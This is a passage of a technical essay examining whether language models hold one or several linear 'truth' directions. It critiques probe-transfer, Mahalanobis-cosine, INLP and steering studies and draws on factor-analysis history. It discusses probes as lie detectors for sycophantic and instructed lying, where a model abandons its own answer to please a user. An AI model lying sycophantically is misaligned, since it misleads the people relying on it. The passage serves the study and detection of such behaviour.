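The number of domains can also matter more than the number of coordinates. Suppose a researcher scores statements with five probes, each trained on a different kind of truth, and proposes a general truth variable behind the five scores. The model then has only those five scores as its tests. Peeters warns that such higher-order factors tend to be highly indeterminate because so few lower-order factors reflect them. With loadings of 0.6, ρ² would be 0.74, and two equally valid versions of "general truth" could correlate at only 0.48. To raise that minimum to 0.91,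 the researcher would need forty kinds of truth, or would have to use the activations themselves instead of the five scores.

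## Do near-orthogonal probes from different tasks show different notions of truth?

The searches described so far returned perpendicular directions because their rules required it. Researchers who train a separate probe for each task, with no such rule, also tend to get directions at wide angles to each other. Several papers conclude that a model has different notions of truth for different tasks. The angles alone are weak evidence for this, because a single truth variable can produce nearly perpendicular probes if the noise differs between tasks or if there is little training data. It is better evidence when a probe trained on one task fails on another, but a single truth variable can also produce such failures.

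### Seven question-answering tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had three models answer questions from seven datasets. Four cover general knowledge (NQ, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD), one covers biology (BioASQ), and two contain arithmetic word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. They trained a logistic regression probe to predict that judgement from the activation at the end of the answer.

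In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal. The TriviaQA and NQ probes were the exception, with a cosine above 0.7. The probes for TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA worked on each other's questions, while those for biology and arithmetic stayed isolated. Across all pairs, cosine correlated with how well a probe transferred, with a coefficient of 0.59.

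The cut-off of 0.5 is generous. Activations in this model have 3,584 coordinates, so the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.017. Roger treated a cosine of 0.4 as large, but it would count as near-orthogonal under the 0.5 cut-off.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of probes shared fewer than 15% of their non-zero coordinates. However, when several coordinates carry nearly the same information, this penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data determine which. Two probes can therefore use different coordinates to read the same variable.

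Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. Weighted sums of the six other tasks' single-task probes also did worse, as did a nonlinear classifier. But one linear probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven single-task probes, which seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that the geometries of truth are "irreconcilable".

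Adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as training on all the tasks together. Azizian and colleagues take this as confirmation that the probes are nearly orthogonal, since overlapping probes would have interfered with each other. But only probes that point in opposing directions interfere. Seven identical probes would also work well when added up, because their sum would be a longer copy of the same probe.

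Another problem is that the labels record whether the model answered correctly. A probe can partly predict this from the question's difficulty, without any information about whether the model takes its answer to be true. The model probably represents difficulty differently in biology and arithmetic, so these probes could point in different directions even if it represented truth identically in both.

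### One truth vector, two nearly perpendicular probes

Suppose that truth shifts three coordinates equally in both biology and arithmetic:

h = t(1, 1, 1) + noise

As before, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, with variances of 0.1, 10 and 0.5 in biology and 10, 0.1 and 0.5 in arithmetic. Each weight in the best probe is that coordinate's shift divided by its noise variance, so the weights are (10, 0.1, 2) for biology and (0.1, 10, 2) for arithmetic. The cosine similarity between the two probes is 0.06.

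| Discriminant probe trained on | Accuracy on biology | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99.97% | 65% |
| Arithmetic | 65% | 99.97% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 94% | 94% |

These results resemble those of Azizian and colleagues, who also found wide angles between probes, poor transfer and a joint probe slightly worse than the specialised ones. Yet the example has only one truth variable, which shifts the activations along the same vector in both tasks. The example doesn't prove that their seven tasks share a truth vector, but it shows that their results can't rule one out. Comparing the tasks' mean differences would be a better test, because these are identical in the example.

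The two comparisons can give different results on real data. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes for six properties of a prompt, such as whether it contains a warning that someone will score the answer. In each of five models, the average absolute cosine between probes was below 0.06, which the paper takes as confirmation of "structural independence". But a single axis accounted for 68–97% of the variance among the raw mean differences. Unless one mean difference was much longer than the rest, all six must lie close to a single line, even though the probes are nearly perpendicular.

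### The same statements with and without an instruction

Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same statements about cities either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?", without changing the labels. For simple statements, negations and conjunctions, the probes trained with and without the question were almost orthogonal. Probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with each other. If near-orthogonal probes always showed different notions of truth, the model would have one notion for reading "Paris is in France" and another for checking it.

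Instructing the model to judge correctness also improved transfer between tasks. Without the instruction, a probe trained on two-step sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" transferred weakly to the city statements. With it, the probe's average AUROC on those statements was 0.96, and a probe trained on one-step sums reached 1.0. In this setting, the same direction separates true from false statements in both arithmetic and geography.

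The choice of layer also matters. Truth became decodable in early to middle layers for simple facts and much later for arithmetic, so an early-layer comparison pairs a result the model has already computed with one it hasn't.

Poulis and colleagues also found failures that an instruction didn't fix. One task involves deciding whether, for example, exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on a two-city version scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city task, while a probe trained on the five-city task itself reached 0.82. They argue that the model must therefore represent the answer. But 0.82 is far from perfect, and they acknowledge that probes may pick up other features that correlate with truth. The two-city probe may have failed because the model has trouble counting, since a probe can't transfer to a truth value that the model has only partly computed.

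### Directions from fifty examples

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses mean differences, which avoids the problem of differently weighted noise. For each of fifty questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right answer, then averaged the differences. They did this for ARC-Challenge (school science questions), high-school biology questions from the MMLU benchmark, and TruthfulQA.

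In three of the five models tested, all cosines between the three directions were below 0.16 in absolute value, and the largest in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.10. The other two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, had cosines of up to about 0.3. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent different notions of correctness in "geometrically independent subspaces".

How far a cosine of 0.16 is from chance depends on how evenly the vectors spread in all directions. Random vectors spread evenly in 4,096 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so 0.16 would be ten standard deviations from zero. Activations spread less evenly. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimension of their own activations, roughly the number of directions that hold most of the variance, below 100 out of 8,192. Random vectors with that spread would have cosines with a standard deviation of about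 0.1. Recomputing the directions with shuffled labels would show how large cosines get by chance in a given model.

Sampling error pulls the cosines towards zero. Spearman described the same problem for test scores in 1904, when he showed that measurement error makes two traits look less correlated than they are. His correction for attenuation carries over to directions. Suppose that each estimated direction is the true one plus an error, and that the errors are spread over many dimensions. The errors are then nearly perpendicular to everything else, so they barely change the dot product of the two estimates, but they do make both vectors longer. This gives

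observed cosine = true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the first direction, the cosine between two estimates of it from separate samples, and r₂ is the same for the second. Suppose that directions from two halves of the data have a cosine of 0.3 for each task, and that the cosine between tasks is 0.15. If the 0.15 also comes from half-samples, the corrected cosine is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. If it comes from the full data, where directions are more reliable (about 0.46 instead of 0.3), the corrected cosine is 0.33.

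Armstrong and colleagues don't report such reliabilities, but their other numbers allow a rough estimate. For each model, they report the length of the average difference vector divided by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate across examples. In Llama-3.1-8B this ratio is 11.2, so the squared length is 125 in units of that variance. Averaging fifty vectors with 4,096 coordinates leaves noise with a squared length of about 4,096/50 = 82. The signal is therefore about 35% of the squared length, a reliability of about 0.35.

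The table shows the results of this calculation for all five models. The calculation uses the ratio for the ARC direction and assumes that the other two directions are equally reliable.

| Model | Estimated reliability | Largest cosine between tasks | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.38 | below 0.16 | below 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.62 | below 0.16 | below 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
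| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the widest angles and also the least reliable direction. These estimates may overstate the noise, because doubling the sample to 100 questions should have lowered Gemma's ratio from 10.0 to about 8.8, but it fell only to 9.7. Sampling error weakens the claim that the directions are independent, but even after correcting for it, they are far too different to support the idea of a single correctness direction.

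The biology direction was probably the least reliable of the three. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it picked right answers to biology questions no more often than the model's own answer probabilities did, while the ARC direction beat those probabilities by 20 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the small, noisy MMLU samples, which have 10 to 30 examples per subject. If so, the low cosine between the ARC and biology directions mostly reflects those samples rather than the model.

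The evidence for TruthfulQA is stronger. In the same model, TruthfulQA's own direction improved on the answer probabilities by 42 points on TruthfulQA, while the ARC direction improved on them by only 5. But TruthfulQA's correct answers may differ from popular misconceptions in style as well as truth. A classifier that sees only the wording, like Garg's, would show how much of the gain is due to style.

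### Transfer between kinds of truth and lying

Ying and colleagues ran a larger set of transfer experiments on Llama-3.3-70B. Their true and false statements covered definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

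Transfer broke down on the sycophantic lies mentioned earlier and on a second kind of lying, where these probes also scored about 0.55:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The researchers first asked the model science questions to learn its own answers. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who proposed an answer. If the model dropped its own answer for the user's, this counted as a lie. In the honest cases, the user proposed the model's own answer.
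- **Expectation-inverted lying.** A prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as a lie. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 on this label, and a probe for what the user expects should score near 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither.

A probe trained on all the datasets together matched the best specialised probes on each of them. Similarly, Bao and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements about six topics also worked on conjunctions, disjunctions and question answering. A direction that works on many tasks might still be a blend of several variables.

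### A cosine that takes account of the data

The ordinary cosines between Ying and colleagues' probes were near zero for most pairs of tasks, even for definitions and empirical facts, where transfer was almost perfect. Each probe had 8,192 weights, but most types of truth had only about 1,200 statements, so many different weight vectors separate the training data perfectly, and much of each probe's direction is arbitrary.

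They replaced the ordinary cosine with the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights directions by how much the activations vary along them. For probe directions a and b,

cos_C(a, b) = aᵀCb / √(aᵀCa × bᵀCb)

Here C is the covariance matrix of the test activations for true and false statements together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the same statements.

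Suppose an activation has three uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 1, 0.0001 and 0.0001. The probes (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have an ordinary cosine of only 0.01, because most of their length lies in coordinates they don't share. But those coordinates hardly vary, so they barely affect the probes' scores, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99.

The Mahalanobis cosine between a transferred probe and the target task's own probe predicted the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. (R² is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for.) *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended this comparison to three models and to 24 datasets that also covered gender and general language tasks. The R² for the Mahalanobis cosine was above 0.93 in every condition,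 while the R² for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06.

They also proved why the relationship is so close. Let D be the transferred probe's separation on the target task, as defined earlier. If the classes are equally common and the scores are Gaussian within each class, the AUROC is Φ(√2 D), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below x. If the target task's own probe is nearly perfect, its scores are nearly a copy of the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is then the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels, which is D/√(1 + D²). As D grows, the AUROC and the cosine level off at such similar rates that plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

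| Separation D | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

The proof makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising, because the predictor and the outcome both measure how well the transferred probe's scores match the target labels. The method therefore needs labelled data from the target task, so it can't be used to predict whether a probe will fail on a new kind of lie before labels are available. Its R² also falls to 0.79 when the target task's probe is a mean difference.

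A low Mahalanobis cosine doesn't prove that there is a second truth variable either. In the biology and arithmetic example, both tasks share one truth vector, but the two probes' scores on arithmetic correlate at 0.37, which matches the biology probe's poor transfer.

### What is left of the claim

Azizian and colleagues are right to warn that a probe trained on one task can fail badly on another, and that nobody should use it as a general lie detector without testing it on the new task. Reasonable evidence also suggests that truth doesn't shift activations along exactly the same vector everywhere, since the corrected cosines are well below 1, and Ying and colleagues could erase one type of truth while leaving others decodable.

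Different vectors still don't necessarily represent different notions of truth. The labels in each task also correlate with other properties, such as the difficulty of a question or the appeal of a misconception, and a mean difference reflects these properties as well as truth. To tell the notions apart, researchers would need statements that are true in one sense and false in the other, just as they need statements that separate truth from association.

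Sycophantic lying is the best candidate for a real difference, but the format of the data could also explain it. For four of Ying and colleagues' five types of truth, the statements are complete claims, while a sycophantic lie has the form "I believe the best answer is (D)", whose truth depends on text earlier in the prompt. Format can't be the whole explanation, because ethical judgements such as "This is wrong" also depend on earlier text, and probes trained on them still did poorly on sycophantic lies. Probes for ordinary truth also reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 after the training that turned it into a chat assistant. Two Qwen models showed similar changes, though only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. A useful control would test the same probes on right and wrong multiple-choice answers when no user has suggested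 one. If the probes worked there and failed only under pressure from a user, format would no longer explain the failure.

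## Is a direction that works in every domain one variable or a blend?

Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary truth failed on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all their datasets together worked on every one. That probe may detect one general truth variable or add up several narrower ones. Psychologists have similarly disagreed since 1914 about whether Spearman's g is one ability or a sum of many.

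### Correlations without a general ability

Spearman's evidence for g was that scores on different mental tests correlate in the pattern that a one-factor model predicts. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) recounts how the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised that the data did not require a single common factor. In Thomson's model, the mind contains a very large number of small independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them.

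Suppose there are N elements, each with a variance of 1. A test that adds up 64% of them has a variance of 0.64N, and a test that adds up 36% has a variance of 0.36N. By chance, the two tests share 0.64 × 0.36 = 23% of the elements, so their covariance is 0.23N. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the variances gives

r = √(p₁p₂) = √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of elements that the two tests use. A third test that uses 25% of the elements correlates at 0.40 with the first and 0.30 with the second. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 reproduces all three correlations exactly.

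Three tests are too few to show that such a model could fail, so we can add a fourth that uses 49% of the elements. It correlates with the others at 0.56, 0.42 and 0.35. Spearman's check splits the four tests into two pairs, multiplies the two pairs' correlations, and requires the same product for every possible split. The data pass the check, since 0.48 × 0.35, 0.40 × 0.42 and 0.56 × 0.30 all equal 0.168, yet only 3% of the elements are used in all four tests. If twenty tests each used half the elements, fewer than one element in a million would be used in all of them.

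The pattern is exact only on average, because the overlap between two samples varies. The first correlation would typically fall within 0.005 of 0.48 with 10,000 elements, but would differ from that value by about 0.05 with 100.

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) defends Spearman. Thomson claimed that the laws of probability alone produce the pattern, but Tredoux points out that he also assumed every element could help with any test. That assumption makes each element a small piece of general ability, so Thomson merely replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs".

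Tredoux has a point statistically. The sum of all the elements correlates with each test at exactly the required loading, and the tests no longer correlate once we subtract its contribution. The sum therefore satisfies the equations for g, but it has no effects of its own. If training improved a single element, the sum would rise, and so would scores on the tests that use that element, but the other scores would not change. *Measuring mental capacity* likewise finds that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable but give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

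Thomson's model also has empirical problems. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load highly on g, that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate more strongly than related ones, and that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who revived the argument in *g, a statistical myth* (2007), offered the model as a counterexample, which only has to be possible, and not as "a serious depiction of how thought works".

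### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed a third explanation, which they call mutualism. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for example, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every ability grows until it reaches

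xᵢ = Kᵢ + 0.05 × (the sum of the other fifteen abilities)

Here Kᵢ is the limit ability i would reach on its own. The simulation drew the 16 limits independently for each person, so nobody had a built-in general advantage. The final abilities were uncorrelated without the mutual help but correlated at about 0.5 with it, and a one-factor model then fitted well.

When the equation is solved for all 16 abilities at once, each xᵢ is proportional to Kᵢ + 0.2 × ΣK, where ΣK is the sum of all the limits. Because every ability includes that same sum, any two abilities have a correlation of 0.51. A second simulation, with no mutual help but with limits that correlated at 0.5, gave nearly the same results.

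The evidence for mutualism in real people is weaker. If abilities become correlated by helping each other grow, g should account for more of the variation as children get older. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) looked for this increase in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. It found only a weak rise up to about age 10, and differences in the number of subtests may explain much or all of it.

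All three models can produce the same correlations, but they disagree about what would happen if someone could change one part of the mind.

| Model | Why tests correlate | What a change would do |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | One ability affects every test | Raising g raises every score |
| Thomson | Tests share elements | Raising one element raises only the scores of tests that use it |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other grow | Raising one limit raises that ability most and all the others a little |

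### Reification and group factors

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his followers of reification, or treating a mathematical axis as a thing in the head. His technical argument was that the axes can be rotated. One set includes g, while another explains the correlations equally well with separate verbal, mathematical and spatial abilities and no g. Gould concluded that g can't have "inherent reality".

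Carroll (1995), in *The Mismeasure of Man (commentary by J.B. Carroll)*, replied that factor analysts regard factors as sources of variance, not as things. On this view, factors are comparable to abstractions such as mass and force in physics, and any claim that a factor is a cause is a hypothesis to test later. A careful factor analyst should say this, but "source of variance" is already a causal phrase, and in Thomson's model the variance has thousands of sources.

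Gould's rotation argument also proves less than he thought. In the earlier school example, correlated maths and verbal abilities fitted as well as axes that included general ability, but the 0.51 correlation between those two abilities still needs an explanation. Psychologists often explain such a correlation with a hierarchical model, in which a general factor affects the group factors, which in turn affect the tests. In a bifactor model, the general factor instead affects each test directly, alongside one group factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated. For the school example, every test would load at 0.57 on general ability and at 0.57 on either maths or verbal ability. The bifactor model therefore uses three factors to describe correlations that two already reproduce.

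An essay in Cato Unbound (2007) points out that positive correlations are compatible with any number of dimensions, although defenders of g often cite the positive correlations among all ability tests as evidence. In the school example, all the correlations are positive, but they fail Spearman's check because 0.65 × 0.65 is about four times 0.33 × 0.33. A general factor in a hierarchical model isn't reliable evidence of a general ability either. Van der Maas and colleagues strengthened the mutual help within four groups of abilities, weakened it between groups, and obtained four group factors with a general factor above them.

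### When is a factor a cause?

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) starts from the observation that a model's good fit to data does not show that its latent (unobserved) variable exists. It cites a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the results, scored like test answers, fitted a standard latent-variable model perfectly.

Borsboom and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. In a reflective model, the variable comes first and the measurements depend on it. For example, being dominant leads people to agree that they would make good military leaders. In a formative model, the variable summarises the measurements. Someone's socioeconomic status, for instance, rises because their salary rises, not the other way round. They argue that only someone who believes the variable exists independently of the measurements has a reason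 to choose a reflective model. Peterson's *Methodological empiricism* questions whether choices of method commit researchers to such realism.

A probe score is formative in this sense because it is a weighted sum of coordinates. Borsboom (2006) says that similar sums in personality research can't cause the test scores, since the test scores "cause" them. A truth probe may still track a variable that has effects, but the probe's accuracy doesn't make the score itself a cause.

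Even a real latent variable may explain only differences between people. Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in intelligence can cause differences in scores across a population. They deny that this shows intelligence acting within Einstein as he solves a puzzle. Height is different, because we can give Einstein platform shoes and watch him reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person would. Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable must act within individuals if it is a cause at all. Borsboom granted in *What is causal about individual differences?* that this objection spells out the strong assumptions behind such models.

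A probe's accuracy measures how well a direction separates true statements from false ones, whereas steering tests what happens when we change the activation for a single statement along that direction. A general truth variable in the full sense should pass both tests, and pushing an activation along its direction should have the same effect as the natural difference between a true statement and a false one.

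### How a blend can work in every domain

Suppose a model has five unrelated truth variables, one for each of five domains. A statement shifts only the coordinate for its own domain, by +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. Each coordinate also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) then classifies 98.7% of statements correctly in every domain.

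A joint probe can succeed even when the labels have nothing in common. If one coordinate separates true from false statements about cities, another separates favourable from unfavourable film reviews, and a third separates singular from plural nouns, their sum separates all three datasets. So a joint probe's success is not evidence of a general variable. A useful control would be to train a joint probe on the same number of unrelated labels and see whether it does as well.

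Transfer is better evidence, because in this example a probe trained on one domain performs at chance on the others. Each of Ying and colleagues' probes for the five types of ordinary truth also worked on statements of the other four types, so these types must share something.

The domains could still share a collection of Thomson's elements rather than a single variable. Suppose truth in each domain shifts the activations along a random selection of many perpendicular directions, all by the same amount. If two domains use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the directions, the cosine between their mean differences is √(p₁p₂), which is also Thomson's formula for the correlation between two tests. Domains that use 64%, 36% and 25% of the directions have cosines of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The sum of all the directions has a cosine of at least 0.5 with each mean difference and could work as a probe in all three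 domains. But shifting the activations along any one of the directions would affect only the domains that use it.

### General directions first, specific ones second

To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues devised Stratified INLP:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction, and repeat. This gives the general directions.
2. Do the same for groups of domains that still share information.
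3. Run INLP on each domain separately, using what is left. This gives the domain-specific directions.

The order resembles a bifactor model, in which a general factor accounts for what all the tests share and group factors account for the rest. In Llama-3.3-70B, the first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a benchmark of deception about insider trading. Later general directions also did well across domains. Most domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. Ying and colleagues take this as constructive evidence that general and domain-specific directions coexist.

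The number of directions depends on when the researchers chose to stop. The main text describes 14 removals before the domain-specific stage, but an appendix figure shows 22.

### Which of these directions could be leftovers?

INLP can find the same variable again because a probe's direction usually differs from the mean difference. For the general directions, we can say exactly how much of the list this could explain. Let δ₁ to δ_D be the mean differences in D domains, and suppose a researcher deletes their average. Every remaining direction w then satisfies

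w·δ₁ + w·δ₂ + … + w·δ_D = 0

If true statements score higher on average along w in one domain, they must score lower in another, so no remaining direction can give true statements the higher average score in every domain. The second through fifth general directions all depend on the average mean difference not being fully removed, and deleting that one direction would have prevented them.

The same argument applies to each group of domains and each single domain, so only the first direction at each stage could be new. The main text counts eighteen directions that bear on definitional statements, and at most four of them could be new.

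Even the first domain-specific direction can be a leftover. In the earlier example with biology and arithmetic, truth shifted three coordinates by the same vector, (1, 1, 1), and only the noise differed between the tasks. Stratified INLP with discriminant probes would return these directions:

| Direction | Apparent role | Accuracy on biology | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10.1) | General truth | 94% | 94% |
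| (10, 0.1, −1) | Truth in biology | 99.7% | 61% |
| (0.1, 10, −1) | Truth in arithmetic | 61% | 99.7% |

The second direction looks specific to biology, although the example contains only one truth variable. It does badly on arithmetic because the first coordinate is very noisy there. The gap between the average scores of true and false statements is the same in both tasks, so a researcher could detect the leftover by comparing these gaps, but not by looking at accuracy alone.

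### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

Selective erasure avoids some of these problems, because LEACE makes the class means equal in a single step. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth, then retrained probes on every type and tested how well they transferred. The other types remained perfectly decodable.

But the new probes failed completely on some other domains while still working on others, and which ones failed depended on the type of truth the researchers had erased. Ying and colleagues infer that different types of truth have partly overlapping sets of directions, so some directions work in a few domains but not all.

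One general variable plus one specific variable per domain could also produce an uneven pattern. Suppose each domain's mean difference is the sum of a shared vector and a specific vector, and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. The shared vector has a squared length of 1, and the specific vectors have squared lengths of 0.05 for domains A and B and 1 for domain C. If noise is equal in all directions, the cosine between two mean differences indicates how well probes transfer between those domains.

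| Pair | Cosine before erasure | After erasing a type with a specific part of 0.05 | After erasing a type with a specific part of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| A and C | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

No direction in this example works in only some of the domains, but erasure hurts some pairs much more than others, and the damage depends on which type is erased.

Ying and colleagues also fitted a model that assigns a "capacity" to every possible set of domains. They say the model mathematically validates their hypothesis because the largest capacities went to sets of three to six domains. But the model assumes that erasing one type destroys everything it shares with any other type, whereas LEACE removes only one dimension for a true/false label. In the example above, 5% or 33% of the shared vector's squared length survives, depending on the erased type. In the fitted model,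 whatever survives can only come from directions that the erased type never used, so the model is biased towards partial sharing.

### What happens when researchers push

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B along one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones. They used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured how steering along each direction changed the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

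The domain-specific directions raised this quantity by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, and the sycophancy direction lowered it more. If the correct answer had been ten times as probable as the wrong one, the domain-specific directions would have raised that ratio to about 10.5, and the general direction would have lowered it to about 9.3. The paper describes no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it is hard to know whether changes this small have anything to do with truth.

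The size of the effect also depended on how confident the model already was. For the tenth of questions on which it most favoured the correct answer, the averages were about +0.10 and −0.11. For the tenth on which it did worst, they were close to zero. A general change in confidence could produce much the same pattern. If a push made every preference 1% stronger, a log ratio of 10 would rise by 0.10 and a log ratio of 0 wouldn't move. One could test this by steering on text where truth plays no role and comparing likely with unlikely continuations.

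If the effects are real, the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and only the specific ones may influence the output, as Ying and colleagues suggest. Their experiment can't confirm this, because Stratified INLP removes the general direction before it looks for specific ones. The specific directions it finds are therefore perpendicular to the general one and can't be its components. The effects of small pushes roughly add up, so a blend of helpful directions should help. For the blend to have no effect, at least one component would have to do harm, and sycophancy is the obvious candidate. A direct test would be to steer with each domain's original mean difference and then with their sum.

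Alternatively, the model may have a general truth variable but not use it for this task. A variable that tracks whether a completed statement is true could matter when the model is asked to check a claim but play no part in recalling a name. The general direction made both answers more probable, the wrong one disproportionately. This is easier to explain if the variable makes the model more likely to assert whatever comes next than if it selects correct answers.

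The simplest explanation, which Ying and colleagues raise, is the choice of questions. SimpleQA tests factual recall, and many of the specific directions came from datasets of facts, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lies. The harm done by the sycophancy direction fits this explanation. The ranking might reverse on a test of whether the model gives in to a mistaken user. Until someone runs such a test, the difference between +0.05 and −0.07 is weak evidence about whether general truth is one variable or a blend.

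## Do separate directions do separate work inside the model?

Two truth directions do separate work if changing the activation along one has different effects from changing it along the other. Researchers have found many perpendicular directions that alter a model's answers, but they usually measured only one kind of answer, so most of these experiments can't show that the directions do separate work.

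### Steering and ablation

The two common ways to change an activation during a run are steering and ablation. Steering adds the same multiple of a vector v for every statement, so h becomes h + αv. Ablation removes the component along v during the run, whereas INLP removes it from stored activations. Researchers often ablate at every layer because later layers might otherwise add the component back.

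Factor analysts rarely had this kind of evidence, so they couldn't settle the dispute between Spearman and Thomson from test scores alone. With a language model, the runs with and without a push are otherwise identical, so any difference between them must come from the push.

That still doesn't show that the push acted through the variable the researcher had in mind. Ablation is especially easy to misread. Suppose activations average 11 along v for true statements and 9 for false ones. Ablation sets both to 0, far below the value for any false statement. If the model then calls a true statement false, it may be responding to an extreme value rather than to missing information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measures such changes on a scale where +1 is the statement's own value, −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway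 between. On this scale, ablating the true statement in the example is a dose of −10.

### Truth cones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for several perpendicular directions that all control a model's answers to factual statements. They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to respond "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. Their search adjusts a vector v step by step to reduce a loss with three parts:

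L = a·L_add + b·L_ablate + c·L_retain

- L_add is low if the model answers "Yes" to false statements after the researchers add v.
- L_ablate is low if the model answers "No" to true statements after they remove the component along v.
- L_retain is low if the intervention barely changes the model's responses to ordinary instructions over 30 tokens.

To find several directions, they ran the search on a set of vectors that had to be perpendicular to each other and have length 1. All the sums of these vectors with non-negative weights form a cone. They tested each cone with 64 random directions inside it and measured how often the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

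| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B each have a cone of at least five dimensions that controls truth, and suggest that its directions correspond to things like certainty or subject area. But one direction switched nearly every answer in all five models, which left almost no answers for the others to switch.

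A single variable could also produce such a cone. Let g be the direction in which a small push raises the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" the fastest. A small push in any other direction has an effect proportional to its cosine with g. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with g, and every non-negative mixture of them then has at least that cosine. If 45% of the full effect is enough to change the answer, every direction in the cone changes it, even though they all act through the same preference. Ablation is also a push along v, with a length that depends on the activation. The switching rate can't distinguish one variable from several, because it measures only how often the answer changes.

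The random test directions are also weak evidence about the individual axes. In five dimensions, a typical mixture has a cosine of almost 0.9 with the centre of the cone, so the test mostly covers mixtures of all five vectors.

Yu and colleagues then compared the cones with the mean difference δ. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with δ, and the others had cosines of around 10⁻⁹. They take this to mean that δ captures only one facet of truth. But even random vectors in this space typically have cosines millions of times larger, so the procedure almost certainly forced the later vectors to be perpendicular to δ, and their tiny cosines aren't evidence about the model.

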